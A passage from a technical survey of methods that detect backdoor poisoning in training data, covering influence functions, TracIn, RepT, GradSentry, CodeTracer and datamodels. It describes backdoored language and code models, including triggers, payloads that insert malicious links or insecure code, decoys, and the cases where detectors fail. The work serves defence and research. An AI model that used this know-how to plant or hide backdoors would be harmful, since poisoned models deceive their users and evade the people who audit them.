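2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, $Q_A$ and $Q_G$. Each pair, with one eigenvector from each matrix, is one direction in the space of the layer's weights.
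3. Measure the average squared gradient $s_{ij}$ along each of these directions.
4. To apply the inverse to a gradient matrix $V$, rotate it to $Q_G^\top V Q_A$, divide each entry by $s_{ij} + \lambda$, and rotate it back.

An older method, K-FAC, skips step 3 and multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$ instead. This is correct only if the size of the input is unrelated to the size of the gradient, and a trigger may break this assumption. Suppose a trigger feature and the gradient are both 1 in the same 10% of examples and 0 in the rest. K-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The measured value is 0.1, so without damping K-FAC would overstate influence along this direction tenfold.

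Neither version accounts for interactions between layers. This could matter for backdoors like those that Khilar studied, which had redundant parts in several layers.

### Small changes, and poisoned examples that act as a group

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Fine-tuning often stops after one or two passes through the data, before the gradient is zero, so the formula describes a slightly different model from the one under investigation. But if training continues until the loss vanishes, as in some of Khilar's runs, every influence score is practically zero.

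The formula also describes a tiny change to one example, but a backdoor comes from many poisoned examples that all train the same response. To see how much this matters, let a model's only weight, $w$, be the strength of the backdoor. Each of 100 poisoned examples has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and a penalty of $\tfrac12 w^2$ pulls $w$ towards zero. The total is smallest at $w = 100/101$, or about 0.99.

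The influence function correctly predicts that deleting one poisoned example lowers $w$ by about 0.0001. The predictions for all 100 add up to a drop of about 0.01, but deleting all 100 removes the backdoor completely and lowers $w$ by 0.99, about a hundred times as much. Each example has little influence because the other 99 are enough to keep the backdoor in place. The scores can still rank the examples correctly, since clean examples without the trigger would score exactly zero here, but in a real network noise could easily hide such small scores.

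*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the training loss of all the poisoned examples by a single weight $\beta$, which runs from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a fully poisoned one. It then plots the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$. The faster this curve falls, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. Its slope at $\beta = 0$ equals the sum of the influences of every poisoned example on every triggered test input.

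For simple classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines, the curve falls faster with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, or weaker regularisation. Some of the regularised classifiers were accurate on clean images and still resisted the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues also looked at the seven training images with the most influence on a test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was strongly regularised.

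The slope does not accurately predict the effect of adding all the poison. In the one-weight model, $w = 100\beta/(100\beta+1)$, and the slope at $\beta = 0$ is 100. Extending that slope to $\beta = 1$ gives a backdoor strength of 100, but the actual strength is 0.99. So the same formula overstates the group's effect a hundredfold at the clean model and understates it a hundredfold at the poisoned one.

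In deep networks too, the slope is evidently a poor guide to how well the finished backdoor works. Cinà and colleagues consider the exact formula unstable for these networks, so they estimated the slope from the change in loss between $\beta = 0$ and a small positive value. On a scale with a maximum of 1, a ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs had a slope of 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in one case and 88% in the other. The scale compresses large slopes, which may hide some of the difference between the two.

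### Do the predictions hold in language models?

Luo and colleagues tested influence scores by retraining. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to score every training example for its influence on abstention, the model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They then doubled the weight of the top 2.5% or the bottom 2.5% of examples, or deleted one of these groups, and trained again. Each run started from the same model and used the data in the same order.

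Doubling the weight of the top group should have increased abstention, and deleting the group should have reduced it, but the effects were weak, changed during training, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Other weights did not produce the expected pattern either. A test on the refusal of harmful requests gave similar results. On one benchmark, the original model scored 0.841, and deleting either the examples that supposedly helped most or those that supposedly did the most harm lowered the score to 0.825.

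The scores were still useful, however. Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that taught the opposite behaviour. The refusal score fell to 0.416 when they did this to the supposedly helpful group, compared with 0.631 for randomly chosen examples. Although the ranking failed to predict the effect of deleting examples, it had found ones on relevant subjects, where changing the answer has a large effect.

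This result is discouraging for influence functions, but backdoors may be an easier case. Examples throughout the training data can teach a model to abstain, and the model may already have learned to do so before fine-tuning. A backdoor usually comes from one limited set of examples, so deleting the whole set before training prevents it.

### Different methods answer different questions

The dot product and the inverse Hessian were both calculated correctly in the worked example, but they gave different results because they estimate different effects. The dot product estimates the effect of taking one more training step on an example, while the inverse Hessian estimates the effect of giving the example more weight and then training to a new minimum. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) that much of the disagreement between influence methods comes from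 such differences rather than from approximation error. Every score depends on the behaviour being explained, the change to the training data, and how the model then retrains.

They measured this with a logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute the effects accurately, and compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings by one training step and by the inverse Hessian had a $\tau$ of only 0.04. Rankings for the loss on a test image and for the logit of its correct class had a $\tau$ of 0.41. The ranking for deleting an example was nearly the same as the ranking for slightly increasing its weight, with a $\tau$ of 0.98, but $\tau$ fell to 0.77 for larger increases. In a small convolutional network, the rankings for deletion and for extra weight were practically unrelated.

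The inverse Hessian can still help to find bad data. Li and colleagues gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, then ranked all the images by their estimated harm to predictions on a trusted set. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is about 0.2 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. With the loss on trusted images as the behaviour, dot products reached 0.40 and an inverse-Hessian method reached 0.54. TracIn, which adds up dot products over checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), reached only 0.35 with the loss, but had the best result, 0.60, with the model's score for the correct class.

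### A backdoor with decoys

The same study tests a backdoor with a two-part trigger. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, 500 of them poisoned. Each poisoned question belongs to a "Review Set" and ends with a note that a "calibration protocol" is active. Its answer gives the normal explanation and then the wrong letter. Another 500 questions contain the same note but belong to a "Practice Set" and have correct answers, so a method that only finds the note will flag as many harmless examples as poisoned ones. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time, and accuracy was about 94% when only one of the two conditions held.

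The study compared four gradient methods: TracIn, GradSim, TRAK and LESS. GradSim takes dot products at the finished model, TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, and LESS uses cosine similarity after adjusting for the optimiser. The table shows the AUPRC for two choices of $f$, averaged over three runs. Random selection scores about 0.10.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Score of the answer letter |
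|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The choice of $f$ matters because only one letter of the response is wrong. In a response of 40 tokens, that letter accounts for only one of the 40 terms in the average loss, so the gradient mostly reflects the explanation. TracIn's large advantage probably comes from the early checkpoints, where the poisoned examples still have large gradients, so it depends on those checkpoints having been saved.

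Li and colleagues then deleted the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained. Attack success fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when every poisoned example was removed, and clean accuracy hardly changed. About 84% of the deleted examples were poisoned, so roughly 80 of the 500 poisoned examples stayed in the training set, apparently too few to sustain the backdoor. TracIn flagged only 0.1% of the decoys, while a simple comparison of representations flagged 21%, twice as many as random selection.

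The method is less reliable on other models. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time. Simple representation similarity scored 0.63 on Llama. The investigator also has to start from the right output. With three other combinations of question and target answer, no choice of $f$ scored above 0.31.

### Representation gradient tracing

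*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team, takes gradients with respect to representations instead of weights. Its method, RepT, describes each example with two vectors from one layer. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the question. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the response's first token, which shows how that representation would have to change to make the recorded answer more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the triggered test case.

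RepT uses the layer whose representations differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if the similarity between adjacent layers has no clear minimum. It needs no Hessian, and the vectors are short enough to store for every example.

For the backdoor test, the researchers took 5,000 ordinary instructions, added the prefix "TY" to 5% of them and changed the sentiment of their answers. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in all three models. The table gives the share of poisoned examples among the 250 highest-ranked examples. Because there were 250 poisoned examples, this is also the share of all poisoned examples that each method found. A random ranking would find 5%.

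| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 6.8% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| LESS | 7.2% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The methods based on weight gradients did hardly better than chance here, but the ordinary influence function did well when the poisoned data taught the model that the symbol for silver is "Na". In that case, 76% to 98% of its top ten examples were poisoned. This may be because the error is in a single token, while a change of sentiment is spread over a whole answer. TracIn's later success with the answer letter also suggests that part of the failure came from the choice of $f$ rather than from weight gradients themselves.

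Normalising the gradients had a similarly uneven effect. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so plain dot products give them higher scores whatever they contain. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B to trace harmful answers to harmful training data, normalising raised TracIn's precision in the top ten from 3.5% to 63.5%. On the backdoor, precision rose only from 3.8% to 12.4%.

RepT's near-perfect result comes from an easy test. All poisoned prompts begin with the same two letters and no clean prompt does, so a method that only recognised the prefix would score just as well. The data contain no decoys like the harmless calibration notes. RepT also uses the gradient at the first token of the response, so it should do worse when the payload comes late, as in the science questions, where the wrong letter appears only at the end of each response, after an explanation.

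The method can also score individual tokens in a training example. In the silver case, it highlighted "Na" in the poisoned answers. These scores cover only the response, so they point to the payload. The investigator still has to work out the trigger from what the poisoned prompts share.

RepT is faster than both the influence function and LESS. On a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, RepT traced harmful data in 0.37 hours, while the influence function took about 20. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours, LESS took 140 hours, and the influence function ran out of memory. But a high similarity does not estimate the effect of deleting an example, so the investigator should confirm the result by retraining without the suspected examples.

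### Tracing backdoored code completions

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, avoid gradients altogether. They study models that complete a programmer's code and have learned to insert a security flaw. In one example, the model is asked for a function that displays a web page, and it writes code that loads the jinja2 library under another name and calls an unsafe function. The investigator has this completion, its prompt and the fine-tuning data. Their method, CodeTracer, has three steps:

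1. A separate language model reads the completion and describes the flaw in a standard form, including ways to disguise it.
2. A code encoder, which turns code into vectors, compares the malicious snippet with every function in the training files. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
3. The language model reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

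The training set contained 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 0.025%. Across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it found left attack success at 3% or less. One search took 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents. CodeTracer also remained accurate with eight million clean files and against attackers who padded their code or added comments to mislead the language model.

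In one test, CodeTracer flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, along with 40 of the 80,000 clean ones. The false-positive rate was only 0.05%, but precision was about 33%. An investigator trying to find out who planted the flaw would have to read about 60 files, which is manageable.

The ten main competing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files, but several were designed for other tasks, such as finding which retrieved document misled a chatbot. Gao and colleagues excluded gradient methods because companies seldom keep the gradients from training, but an investigator with the weights and the data can compute them again. A stronger reason to exclude these methods is the amount of computation this would take for millions of files.

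CodeTracer finds files that resemble the flaw, whether or not they caused it, so it would also match insecure code written without malicious intent. It also needs a payload that someone can recognise in the training data, such as a dangerous function call. In Khilar's capital-city model, however, the payload is agreement with the user, and a search for text that resembles "Quito" would also return every correct answer about Ecuador.

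### Tracing unsafe behaviour that has no trigger

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without a planted backdoor. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used this case in *Follow the Gradient* to test whether gradients can connect a behaviour to training data that look nothing like it. They collected harmful answers from two such models and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

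A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%. The code and the harmful answers are linked, but in the Qwen model the link is too weak to identify individual examples.

Their method leaves out the inverse Hessian, compresses the gradients, and uses only the last four blocks of layers. This made it fast enough to process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of known unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. They tested the models with an attack that adds an optimised string of text to harmful requests. After training on all the data, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time on Qwen, 38% on Llama and 48% on Olmo. After the removal, the rates were 37%, 30% and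 41%. When a language model instead chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, they were 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

These removals changed behaviour, but the deletions by Luo and colleagues did not. The removals covered eight times as large a share of the data, which is consistent with the finding that examples matter more as a group than individually, but the two studies also used different data and measured different behaviours. The gradients for all three models came from a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a small model can be good enough for filtering. Using the suspect model itself is safer for tracing a particular answer, because Reddy and colleagues also found that one model's gradients are not always suitable for tracing another model's answers.

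## Influence and gradient screening when no triggered output is known

Finding poisoned examples by tracing an output to its training data requires a triggered output, which a defender checking a new dataset seldom has. Ordinary outputs are a poor replacement because a backdoor is meant to leave them unchanged. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the poisoned example's influence on the triggered input was about 0.2. Its influence on a test input without the trigger, with gradient (0.5, 0), is only 0.5 × 0.1 / 100, or 0.0005.

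A defender who can guess the payload can write a suitable output by hand. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues searched harmless-looking instruction data for gradients that resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on the 100 best matches raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. This approach suits payloads that a defender would think to look for, but a defender would be unlikely to guess that a model agrees with false statements about capital cities after the words "Quartz ledger:".

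Without a guess, the defender can still use the training set, since most poisoned examples already pair a triggered input with the payload.

### Self-influence

The simplest approach is to use each training example as its own test case. The influence formula then becomes

$$I_{\text{self}}(z) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z) = \sum_i \frac{(u_i \cdot \nabla L(z))^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Hessian. This is the squared length of the gradient, with the part along each direction divided by the curvature there. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, it is the ordinary squared length. Divided by the number of training examples, it predicts how much the loss on $z$ would rise if the defender deleted $z$ and retrained. A high value means that the model handles the example well only because it trained on it.

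The two examples from the previous section show the effect of the inverse Hessian. The clean example that is hard to fit has the gradient (2, 0), and the poisoned one has (0.1, 0.2). Their squared lengths are 4 and 0.05, so a test for long gradients would pick the clean example. With curvatures of 100 and 1 in the two coordinate directions, their self-influences are 0.0400 and 0.0401. The inverse Hessian therefore removes the eightyfold gap, but the two scores are still too close to single out the poisoned example.

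Rare, honest examples are a bigger problem. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ training examples contain a feature that should raise the output to 1, and that one weight $w$ handles this feature alone. Each of these examples has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and a small penalty $\tfrac12 c w^2$ on the average loss pulls $w$ towards zero. The curvature along $w$ is $k/N + c$, and training leaves each example with an error of $c/(k/N + c)$, so

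$$I_{\text{self}} = \frac{c^2}{(k/N + c)^3}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $c = 0.001$, the formula gives:

| Examples with the feature | Remaining error | Self-influence of each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 579 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 942 |

A single photograph of an unusual dog scores over a thousand times as high as one of 500 poisoned images that share a trigger. If one poisoned image is deleted, the other 499 make up for it, but nothing else in the data replaces the dog. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring images therefore loses the rare clean examples first. This harms the model because, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out, many features that help a model to generalise occur in only a few examples.

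Loss is no better as a score. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, ranked fine-tuning examples by loss and found no poisoned examples among the top 1,000, probably because the model had already learned them well.

*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph (2021)* computes the influence of every training example on every other and looks for examples that strongly influence each other, on the assumption that they share a trigger. For text, it computes the influence on each word of the other example and keeps the largest value, so that a long sentence does not dilute the effect of one trigger word. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs.

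### Filtering by gradients before fine-tuning

Two filters for language models compute each example's gradient before the model is fine-tuned on the suspect data, because the gradients of poisoned examples shrink as the model learns the backdoor.

Both filters use the output layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the last representation into a score for every token. For an answer with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the gradient is

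$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top,$$

where $h_t$ is the representation at position $t$, $p_t$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others. Each token of the answer adds one outer product, which is large if the model did not expect that token.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced the filter GraCeFul. It works in four steps:

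1. Compute the output-layer gradient for each example.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keep the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce this to 32 numbers per example.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller cluster.

The researchers expected low frequencies to be informative because earlier work had found that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at those frequencies. But the rows of this matrix are tokens, which have no spatial order as pixels do, so the transform may serve mainly to compress the gradient.

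Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately instead. GradSentry takes one eighth of the rows and columns of the gradient matrix and finds its 16 largest singular values. It divides them by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, then computes the normalised entropy

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four singular values (and ln 4 in place of ln 16), the values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.51, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. GradSentry flags scores above a threshold, which it sets at the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

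Zhao and colleagues compared the filters on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned, and also tested CUBE, an older method that clusters representations. The table gives recall and then precision for a trigger made of rare words. Precision was calculated here from their recall and F1 scores.

| Question-answering dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 35% | 89% / 100% | 100% / 56% |
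| FreebaseQA | 100% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |
| CoQA | 100% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| NQ | 100% / 55% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 95% |

Removing the examples that GradSentry flagged lowered attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Removing those that GraCeFul flagged did so in 15, even on WebQA, where it missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples. GradSentry was also faster, taking 99 seconds on WebQA compared with GraCeFul's 194.

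The choice of layer matters for both methods. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first layer instead of the output layer, the backdoors survived, with success rates of 60% to 99%. With GradSentry, a middle layer gave an F1 score of 18% at the automatic threshold but 95% at the best possible threshold. That layer's scores separated poisoned from clean examples fairly well, so the low F1 score was mostly due to the automatic threshold.

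GraCeFul assumes that poison is the smaller cluster, so it removes the clean data when most examples are poisoned. It also splits clean data in two, as activation clustering does. GradSentry had a recall of 100% at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 score was 82% at rates up to 5% and 99% at rates above 50%. Part of this rise is expected, because F1 increases with the poison rate even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. A filter that catches all the poison and flags 3% of clean examples would have an F1 score of 40% at a poison rate of 1% and 99.8% at 90%.

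In all these attacks, the payload is the same. The model gives its normal answer, then adds a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link. This probably makes the poisoned examples much easier to find, since the same unexpected tokens contribute to each one's gradient, which would cluster those examples together whatever the trigger is. It may also explain why GradSentry caught a Biblical-style trigger as easily as a rare word, although the word-deletion method SCOUT failed on style triggers about half the time.

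GradSentry's score may also reflect the length of the answer. A sum of $T$ outer products has at most $T$ non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a one-token answer and its end marker give at most two such values, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 2 / ln 16, or 0.25. The link sentence adds roughly a dozen tokens and raises this limit to about 0.95. Zhao and colleagues instead say the entropy is high because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload from a poisoned example. Testing clean answers as long as the poisoned ones would help decide between the two explanations. In Khilar's backdoor, a poisoned answer is "Quito" in place of "Lima", with no extra text for either filter to detect.

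### Influence before and after a change of meaning

Li's method computes each fine-tuning example's average influence on a set of test inputs, rewrites the inputs to say the opposite, and computes the influence again. A clean positive review should push the model towards "positive" on a favourable test sentence and away from it on the negated version, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned example teaches the model to answer "positive" whenever the trigger appears, and negating the sentence leaves the trigger in place. The method therefore flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps the same sign.

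The main experiment uses T5-small, an early, very small language model. From a pool of 50,000 examples covering ten tasks, Li took 1,000, replaced people's names with "James Bond", and labelled all 1,000 examples positive. After fine-tuning, the share of positive answers on 32 other tasks was 64.4%, compared with 62.1% for a model trained on clean data. On the most affected tasks, the share rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

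Accuracy on selected tasks was 56.53% before any fine-tuning and 56.52% after clean training, after poisoning, and after Li removed the suspected poison. Because accuracy barely changed, it can't be used to judge whether the removal repaired anything, but this doesn't mean the attack failed. Li instead uses the share of positive answers, which returned to about the level of the clean model.

Li reports detection results on 1,000 film-review examples, 33 of them poisoned. With one transformation, recall was 100% but precision was only 3.5%, compared with 3.3% for picking examples at random. These figures imply that the method flagged about 940 of the 1,000 examples, so it barely separated poisoned examples from clean ones.

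Li also reports 23 poisoned examples among 653 flagged, again 3.5%. If these came from the full pool, where 2% of examples were poisoned, the precision is somewhat better than chance, but the method found only 23 of 1,000 poisoned examples. For this test Li chose the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words. A defender would need to know the trigger to do that, although Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack.

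Li's improved version uses six transformations. One rule flags the examples whose influence varies most across these transformations, and another flags examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation. The counts below follow from the reported recall and precision.

| Rule | Flagged | Poisoned among them | Accuracy from these counts | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | about 940 | 33 | about 9% | not given |
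| Variance | 50 | 33 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Voting | 30 | 30 | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Combined | 100 | 33 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The voting rule's figures contradict each other. If it flagged 30 poisoned examples and nothing else, it made only three errors in 1,000, but an accuracy of 95.0% means 50 errors. The reported precision of 100% may be the mistake. If "combined" means flagged by either rule, 50 of the combined rule's 67 false alarms must have come from the voting rule alone, which matches the 50 errors implied by the accuracy. The voting rule's precision would then be about 40%. This is only a possible explanation, because the combined rule may be something else, such as flagging the top 10% of scores, but the perfect precision needs checking either way.

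The variance rule's figures are consistent, and placing all 33 poisoned examples in the top 50 would be a strong result. However, the rule does not fit the original reasoning. Two of the six transformations, paraphrasing and reordering clauses, keep the meaning, so a clean example should have an influence of, say, −1 under four transformations and +1 under two, which is a high variance. A poisoned example whose influence does not depend on meaning would stay at +1 throughout and have zero variance. The rule may work because variance also grows with the overall strength of the influence, which may be unrelated to meaning.

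Two further tests used other models. On TinyLlama, with 5% poison and a simple threshold, recall was 100% and precision was 5.9%, again about what chance would give. The other test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems, 1% of which had the answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. The test inputs were the first 100 in the test set, so this is better evidence that the method can work without knowledge of the trigger. Removing the top 100 examples stopped the payload entirely, although about 60 poisoned examples must have remained in the training set of roughly 7,500.

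### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* claims that detection always requires some assumption, and supports this with an experiment on a natural-looking trigger. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Such a dataset contains no evidence of an attacker, since somebody might have collected photographs of cats in hats.

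An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make ordinary ImageNet classifiers predict "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 network more likely to predict "deer". A detector that uses only the data has no basis for classifying a hat as a backdoor trigger but antlers as a feature.

The paper therefore proposes an explicit assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It measures a model's output on an example by the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

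$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more such example. If a trigger does nothing without poison and works well with $p$ poisoned examples, the margin must rise somewhere between 0 and $p$, so the trigger must be strong at some point in that range.

### Datamodels and the search for a group

To estimate strength without knowing the features, the researchers use datamodels. A datamodel predicts the output on one example from the list of training examples that a model saw:

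$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{j \in S'} w_{zj}.$$

Here $S'$ is a random subset of the training data, $f(z; S')$ is the margin on $z$ after training on $S'$, and $w_{zj}$ is the effect of including example $j$ on that margin. A datamodel estimates this effect from the results of actual training runs, whereas an influence function estimates a similar effect from gradients. The strength of a feature is roughly the average effect that examples with the feature have on each other's margins, minus the average effect that all other examples have on those margins.

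Training on one poisoned example should help the model fit the others, so the method looks for a group of examples with large weights between them. An invented case with two poisoned and two clean examples illustrates this. Each row gives the effects on one example's output.

| Output on | Poisoned 1 included | Poisoned 2 included | Clean 1 included | Clean 2 included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
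| Poisoned 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Clean 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each clean example has a larger effect on itself (0.6) than each poisoned one (0.5), so ranking by self-influence would put the clean examples first. But the four entries for the poisoned pair add up to 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the clean pair and at most 1.3 for a mixed pair. The poisoned pair still has the highest total after the method subtracts a correction for examples that help everything.

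Finding the best group in a real dataset is a maximum-sum submatrix problem, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The researchers instead start from a random group and swap members in and out as long as the sum increases. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, because the defender does not know how many examples are poisoned. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores, and the defender removes the top 10%.

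The exact maximum is provably the poisoned set if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the datamodels are accurate enough. The required accuracy is far higher than datamodels can achieve. For example, with 750 poisoned images among 50,000 and a trigger that raises the margin by 10 in total, or 0.013 per poisoned image, the datamodels' mean squared error would have to be below about 0.0000002, even on a generous reading that sets the condition's unspecified constant to 1. The swapping procedure may also miss the exact maximum, so only experiments can show how well the method works.

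For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, those experiments involved training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data. That is twice as many runs as it would take to delete each of the 50,000 images in turn and retrain. The table shows accuracy on triggered images after the defence, so higher is better. The fourth column gives results for an earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model to classify clean ones.

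| Attack | No defence | Spectral filter | Jin and colleagues | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Correct labels, pictures made harder, 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, ordinary pictures, 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Datamodels did well against all eight attacks. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better on six of them but failed to stop the last attack in the table. In that attack, the poisoned pictures have correct labels, so training on them helps the model classify clean pictures.

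### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

A weak trigger could break the assumption. Suppose that 750 images carry a trigger that raises the margin by 1 in total, while 750 deer have antlers that raise it by 5. The antlers are five times as strong on average, so a perfect search would return the deer. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that an attacker would do better to use the antlers as the trigger. This holds only if the attacker wants the label "deer". The weak trigger may produce a different label, and the search would leave it in the data.

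The experiments included two fairly weak triggers, both using poisoned images with correct labels. One lowered accuracy from 87% to 76%, and the other lowered it to 72%. The assumption held for both. With the true list of poisoned images, the estimated strengths separated poisoned images from clean ones with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.970.

The assumption failed on one of the most effective attacks, which poisoned 5% of the training images and gave them wrong labels. The AUC there was only 0.609. Each network trained on half the data and had already learned the trigger from about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.993. The researchers could find and fix this problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

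A strong natural feature causes the opposite error. The method always removes the highest-scoring examples, so on a clean dataset it would delete examples of the strongest natural feature. Across the eight attacks, the removal reduced clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Strong natural features exist in ordinary models and also cause problems for other detectors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers in networks that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering gave overlapping scores to image sets with and without these triggers, and some sets of purely clean images scored highest.

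Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the backdoor does. *FLARE* (2024) examines a related assumption behind many filters, that a network learns the link between trigger and target label more easily than ordinary features. This related assumption often fails for all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger changes each class to a different wrong class, and for untargeted attacks, which have no fixed wrong answer. In an all-to-all attack, training on a triggered cat labelled "dog" does little to determine how the network classifies a triggered truck. The poisoned examples should therefore support each other less, which would also make them harder to find with datamodels.

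### Separating examples by their effect on the weights

Clustering can also use each example's influence on the weights, which requires no test output. The first step in deriving an influence function gives the change in the weights, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, and the next step computes the effect of that change on an output. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first step. It describes each example by its influence on the model's parameters, then applies existing detectors or simple statistics to these descriptions instead of to representations.

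The two-weight example shows why this can help. The poisoned gradient (0.1, 0.2) and the clean gradient (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Dividing by the curvatures of 100 and 1 gives (0.001, 0.2) and (0.02, 0), whose similarity is only 0.005. The rescaled gradients are almost perpendicular, so a clustering method can separate them easily. As before, this requires the trigger's direction to be flat. If the curvatures were swapped, the similarity would be above 0.999 and the gradients would no longer be separated.

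Liu and colleagues tested eight attacks and report that the silhouette score of the clusters was on average 122% higher for influence than for representations. How much this helps in practice depends on the starting score. An increase from 0.3 to 0.67 would make the clusters obvious, but one from 0.05 to 0.11 would leave them no clearer than the splits that activation clustering found in some clean classes.

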